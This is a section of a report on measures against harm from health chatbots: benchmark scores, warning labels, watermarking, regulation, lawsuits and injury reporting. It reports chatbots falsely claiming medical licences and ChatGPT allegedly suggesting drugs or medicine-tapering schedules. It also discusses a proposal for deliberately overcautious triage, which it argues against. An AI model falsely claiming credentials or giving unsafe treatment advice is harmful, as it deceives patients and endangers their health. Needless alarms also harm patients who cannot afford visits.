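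## Measures to reduce the harm

Developers have improved chatbots' health answers, at least on their own tests, and specific warnings make people trust chatbots less. Nobody has yet shown that either measure reduces harm to patients. Labels on machine-written text are easy to evade, and the licensing laws and lawsuits are too new to judge.

### Training and testing on health conversations

The most direct measure is to improve the chatbots' answers. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers by June 2026. The physicians describe what a good answer should include and what is wrong with bad ones, and the company turns their comments into criteria for grading answers.

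OpenAI built a public test, HealthBench, in this way. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 48,000 marking criteria, or roughly ten per conversation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. An answer earns points for each criterion it meets, or loses them if the criterion describes something undesirable. The test uses an LLM, GPT-4.1, to check which criteria an answer meets. The score is the answer's total points as a percentage of the maximum possible.

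For the man who has had a cough for a week and is breathless even at rest, an answer might earn 10 points for telling him to get urgent help, and 5 each for explaining the likely causes, asking about fever and using plain language. A reply that did everything except tell him to get urgent help would score 15 out of 25, or 60%. OpenAI's recent models average slightly less than 60% on HealthBench, and the average can't show whether they lose points for dangerous omissions or minor ones.

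OpenAI published the scores below in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026, along with the newest of the three models. HealthBench Hard contains the most difficult conversations, HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on, and HealthBench Professional covers use by clinicians.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
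| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

The largest gain was on clinicians' tasks. On HealthBench and HealthBench Consensus, the three models score almost the same. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling", the point at which the remaining differences in scores mostly reflect inconsistent marking. If so, we can no longer learn much from the test about whether patients are getting better answers.

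OpenAI adjusts all these scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment:

68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 = 64.7

The adjustment is sensible because some people in the German trial of ChatGPT's advice felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. The system card also shows that tests can go wrong. OpenAI first published incorrect scores for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the test, and replaced them 19 days later.

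OpenAI has also compared its models with doctors. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and other physicians compared these with the models' answers. Across 3,500 answers, the reviewers rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, above the doctors and older models on every criterion. It missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context when it needed some. This is encouraging, but the company ran the comparison itself, and replying to a message is only a small part of what doctors do. In person, they could have asked the patient questions before giving advice.

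### Vetted sources and follow-up questions

A chatbot that retrieves only from guidelines, textbooks and health agencies can't pick up a supplement seller's claims from the web. CORA, the dermatology system, worked this way and improved physicians' accuracy, but its citations seemed to make its wrong answers harder to reject.

How well vetting works also depends on the people who do it. A chatbot limited to peer-reviewed journals would have ignored the blog posts about bixonimania, the invented eye disease, but it could still have retrieved the Cureus article that cited the hoax. A stricter list of sources would exclude more errors, but the chatbot would answer fewer questions. Companies can instead switch off AI answers on risky topics. Çıtak (2026) notes that Google removed some AI features after The Guardian's investigation, although the newspaper found that rewording a search could bring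 a summary back.

Fabricated references are easier to deal with. In 2023, *ChatGPT and the rise of large language models* proposed mandatory digital object identifiers (DOIs), the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles. A program can look up the DOI and check that the title matches before the reader sees the reference. This would catch an invented paper, but not a real paper that fails to support the claim.

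None of this helps if the user has left out an important symptom, so the chatbot needs to ask questions. A short instruction made the models in CARE-Bench do so more often, and interviewing users made SymptomAI's lists of diagnoses more accurate. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant has become better at asking for missing context, but gives no rate. However, some users will leave if they have to answer questions first, and the chatbot should tell a person with chest pain to call an ambulance before it asks anything.

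### Tests with real users before release

Physicians tested Health in ChatGPT, which can draw on users' medical records, before OpenAI released it in July 2026. Physicians are good at spotting wrong answers, but they are poor stand-ins for patients because they know which symptoms to mention. OpenAI also uses simulated users to test long conversations about mental health, and reports in the system card that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the Oxford trial, simulated patients did much better than real people, and their results did not predict where real people would fail.

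A better test would randomly assign members of the public to the new chatbot or to whatever they normally use, and count how many choose the right level of care. In the Oxford trial about 43% did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 48%, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would need

n ≈ 7.84 × [0.43 × 0.57 + 0.48 × 0.52] / (0.05)² ≈ 1,550 people

Paying 3,100 people £2.25 each, as the Oxford participants were paid, would cost about £7,000. Recruitment and analysis would add to this, but the cost can hardly be what stops a large company from running such a test before each major release. The participants would not be ill, so the result would be only a guide to what patients do.

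Tests in real use are harder but possible. HIT Consultant (2026), in an article about OpenAI's products for hospitals, cites a live study at Penda Health in which an AI tool reduced clinicians' errors. The randomised trial that followed at Penda's clinics did not clearly show a benefit to patients. Developers of consumer chatbots need a similar trial with patients as the users.

Observing how people use a chatbot can also reveal problems that no benchmark would. Early users of ChatGPT Health had most of their health conversations outside its dedicated area, so a safeguard that worked only there would not have covered those conversations.

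### Warnings that change trust

Chatbot makers commonly print a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under the conversation. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more specific warnings work better. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group, of 116 people, saw only the standard line. The other four groups, 384 people in total, first read cards that each described a risk, gave an example health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply.

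The cards came in four versions, covering either the risks of LLMs in general or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how LLMs produce such errors. Everyone then read the same five conversations with ChatGPT, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and rated their trust in chatbots for health information from 1 to 5.

| Measure (1–5) | Standard line | Specific warnings |
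|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use them | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The fall in trust was moderate (0.45 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, although the general cards also used health examples. Explaining how LLMs work made no statistically significant difference. Zhou and colleagues had expected people's confidence about when to use a chatbot to rise, but it fell slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant.

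The warning cards had the most effect on people who knew least about LLMs. Among participants who saw only the standard line, those who knew least trusted LLMs most, and the cards narrowed that gap. This result is exploratory and relies on a two-question measure of knowledge. The written comments help to explain why confidence didn't rise. Many participants concluded that they should check important information, but few wrote what they would check or how. One had thought some of the example answers were fine until they read about the mistake on the card, which is roughly what we would expect from Shekar and colleagues' experiment.

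The experiment can't show whether the standard line does anything, because no group went without it. Participants also rated their trust soon after reading a set of warnings, so some may have given the answer that seemed to be wanted. Few users would sit through such cards before asking about a rash, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. (One of the researchers serves on an expert council at OpenAI.)

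The larger problem is that lower trust isn't always an improvement. Suppose a warning makes people equally less likely to follow good and bad answers. If a share *e* of answers is misleading, people reject (1 − *e*)/*e* good answers for every misleading one they reject because of the warning. At the 12.0% rate of unacceptable answers that Xiao and colleagues found for ChatGPT-5.5, that is about seven good answers for each bad one. At 3.3%, their rate of major safety errors, it is about 29. Such a warning does more good than harm only if following a bad answer is, on average, more than that many times as harmful as ignoring a good one. This may be true for questions about chest pain, but probably not for questions about washing hands.

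A useful warning would therefore have to appear when an answer is likely to be wrong or a mistake would be serious, and tell the user what to do. For example, whenever a chatbot gives advice about stopping a prescribed drug, it could tell the user to ring a pharmacist first. Zhou and colleagues also suggest linking each risk to an action like this. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* recommends keeping disclaimers visible throughout a health conversation. That would make them harder to miss, but people learn to ignore a sentence they see every time.

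### Detecting and labelling machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text kept falling behind new models, so *ChatGPT and the rise of large language models* proposed a "detectable-by-design" rule. Companies could release a new model only if people could unequivocally identify its output as machine-written. De Angelis and colleagues conceded that the rule could slow development and that companies might not readily accept it.

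Detectors of machine-written text look for statistical traces in the finished text. LLMs favour probable words, so their text tends to be more predictable than a person's. But a standard drug leaflet is predictable even when a person wrote it, and a few edits can make machine-written text less predictable. Even a good detector's flags will often be wrong when people wrote most of the texts it checks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers sent to a journal are machine-written, and a detector flags 90% of these and 2% of the rest. It will flag 45 machine-written papers and 19 human-written ones, so about three in ten of its flags will be wrong.

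A watermark works better because the developer adds the trace on purpose. In one common design, a secret rule divides the possible next tokens into two halves, "green" and "red", and divides them differently at each step. The model slightly favours green tokens, which readers can't notice. Anyone with the rule can count the green tokens, G, among all the tokens in the text, T, and work out how far the count is from chance:

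z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

In 200 tokens of unwatermarked text, about 100 will be green. If 140 are green, z is 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million times. A 20-token reply would reach the same proportion, 14 green tokens or more, by chance about 6% of the time, so short text is hard to identify. So is a sentence that leaves the model little choice of words, such as one stating the maximum dose of a drug. Rewriting the text with another LLM can also remove most of the watermark.

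An even simpler way for someone determined to deceive is to download a model, which DeepSeek and other developers allow, and run it without the watermark. Detectable-by-design would therefore work better on people who have no wish to hide, such as a hurried blogger, than on those who spread disinformation.

The EU's AI Act includes a milder version of the idea. Developers must mark machine-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December. Since August, anyone who publishes machine-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose that a machine wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception is reasonable for a hospital leaflet that a doctor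 has checked, but it could also cover a mushroom guide that an editor has only skimmed.

Labels also show only whether AI wrote health information, not whether the information is true. An accurate leaflet could carry a label because a clinic used ChatGPT to draft it, while a person's false claim about vaccines would not. The AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, but people who ask ChatGPT about a lump already know this, so a label adds very little in private conversations.

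### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

Regulators in the United States and the EU decide whether software is a medical device largely by its intended purpose. A program that its maker offers for diagnosing or treating disease is usually a device, while one that offers general information usually is not. The maker of a device has to show that it is safe and report serious injuries, which gives companies a reason to describe their products carefully. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) said that ChatGPT Health would "stop short of making formal diagnoses".

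People may not use a product as its maker intends. KFF's poll showed that many use AI to help them decide whether to seek medical care. Under a rule based on intended purpose, the same answer to a woman with chest pain could therefore be regulated in one product and unregulated in another.

Regulators can consider more than a disclaimer, because a company's advertising is also evidence of how it intends its product to be used. OpenAI promotes its models as better at recognising when someone may need professional care, and invites users to compare new laboratory results with old ones. A regulator could reasonably argue that these are medical functions. The company could answer that any health website also explains results.

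Treating every general chatbot as a medical device would cause practical problems. Device approval suits a product that stays the same, but OpenAI replaced its model for free users in March 2026 and again in May. Regulators would also need a way to assess a program that answers questions about headaches, tax and football. It would be easier to regulate particular functions, such as interpreting a user's medical records or recommending a change of dose.

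### Laws against posing as a doctor

Some states aim more narrowly to stop chatbots from claiming qualifications they don't have. Since 1 January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Illinois went further in August 2025 and prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI.

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to customisable characters, under an older law. The state's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a licence to practise medicine or "attempt to offer to practice". In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State accuses the company of the unlawful practice of medicine and asks the Commonwealth Court for an injunction ordering it to stop.

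Under that Act, the state does not have to show that anyone was injured, so it does not have to establish what a patient would have done without the chatbot, which is the hardest problem in the documented cases. It does have to persuade the court that a chatbot's claim to be a doctor amounts to practising medicine or offering to practise it. A company could reply that users know they are talking to fictional characters.

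The conduct extends beyond one company. White (2026) reported in June, in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*, that chatbots on five websites claimed to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence when journalists prompted them. The test doesn't show how often ordinary users see such claims. But a company loses nothing of value by preventing them, and a false claim to be licensed could mislead even a careful reader.

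A law against chatbots posing as doctors does not address most of the harm. ChatGPT gave incomplete advice about double vision without posing as a doctor. The Curbside Chatbots audit found that newer models seldom include a disclaimer that they are not doctors, but omitting a disclaimer is different from claiming a licence.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Scott Winters, the former pastor who had a pulmonary embolism, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. His claims include negligence, or carelessness, and strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless. He also alleges invasion of privacy, unfair competition and the practice of medicine without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block it* (2026). Besides damages, he wants the court to order OpenAI to strengthen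 its safeguards, withdraw GPT-4o, delete related training data and halt Health in ChatGPT until independent auditors have found it safe.

Sam Nelson's parents also allege unlicensed practice and want ChatGPT Health halted. Others have since made similar claims. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another suit, which alleges that the treatment advice ChatGPT gave a man broke California law. These allegations are all untested, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot can practise medicine at all.

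According to EMARKETER, OpenAI defends itself by citing its terms of service, which state that people should not use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, and maintains that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional care. Its spokesperson also said that explaining people's medical decisions by the chatbot alone is an oversimplification, SiliconANGLE reports. In Nelson's case, the company points out that the version he used is no longer available.

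The point about causation is the most persuasive, because a plaintiff generally has to show that the advice led to the injury to win damages, and several of the documented patients had already decided what they wanted to hear. The terms of service are a weaker defence, since few users read them and the product's behaviour may contradict them. Winters alleges that ChatGPT at first told him to see a physician but later dropped this advice and suggested specific drugs. If the transcripts confirm this, the terms will look like a weak safeguard. The improvement in newer models matters for future users, but it is not a defence against a claim about an injury in 2025.

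Even a complete victory for Winters might change less than it seems. He was injured months before ChatGPT Health existed and had been using ordinary ChatGPT. Halting the health feature would stop people from connecting their records, but they could still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions. Winters also requests stronger safeguards on all health questions, which would address cases like his more directly.

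### Reporting injuries

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients and look for patterns. A similar system for chatbots would be more useful than the existing databases, which depend mostly on press coverage. A good report would include the conversation, the model's name and version, what the patient did next, and the medical outcome. Doctors would first have to ask patients whether they had consulted a chatbot.

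One well-documented report could protect many people, because a company that corrects a dangerous answer corrects it for all its users. The company could also search its records for similar conversations. After the bromide poisoning, OpenAI could in principle have counted how many people had asked what can replace chloride and how many replies had suggested bromide without a warning. Outsiders can't search these records, so they can't use individual cases to estimate how often this happens. OpenAI already runs automated monitors that flag possible factual errors in health answers, which suggests that the search is technically feasible.

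A company that is being sued has little reason to look for more victims, so reporting would probably have to be compulsory. Regulators would have to protect the privacy of very personal conversations. They would also receive many reports of people who became ill after using a chatbot but not because of it, as they do with vaccines. The reports would help regulators find dangerous answers, but trials would still be needed to measure how much harm chatbots do overall.

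### People with no other source of advice

The main objection to strict limits is that they would fall hardest on people who can't see a doctor. KFF's polling showed that some people turn to AI because they have no regular provider or can't get an appointment. If a court decided that personal medical advice from a chatbot is unlicensed practice, companies might stop their chatbots from giving any, since no chatbot can hold a licence. An uninsured person with a fever would then have to rely on a search engine and their own judgment.

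EMARKETER recommends training models to be overly cautious about symptoms, drug doses and emergencies. Under the triage rule given earlier, the more harm a needless trip does, the more likely an emergency must be before an adviser should send the patient to hospital. Each false alarm does more harm to a patient who would go into debt to pay for the visit. If a chatbot sends her to hospital for every sore throat, she may stop listening to it before she has a real emergency.

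One reply is that access to advice has value only if the advice helps, and nobody has shown that it helps these patients. That is true, but nobody has shown that they would be better off without chatbots either. A stronger reply is that people without a doctor are also the least likely to have a mistake corrected. They may also get weaker models. SiliconANGLE reports that when Health in ChatGPT launched, free users received GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users received GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model for health.

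The objection is convincing against a ban on health advice, but most of the measures discussed here would not take advice away from anyone. A chatbot can ask how a headache started, warn against stopping a transplant drug and say it is not a doctor, and still answer the question. For a patient who cannot afford a doctor, it can also name a free clinic or a nurse's telephone line, which would be more useful than another reminder to consult a professional.
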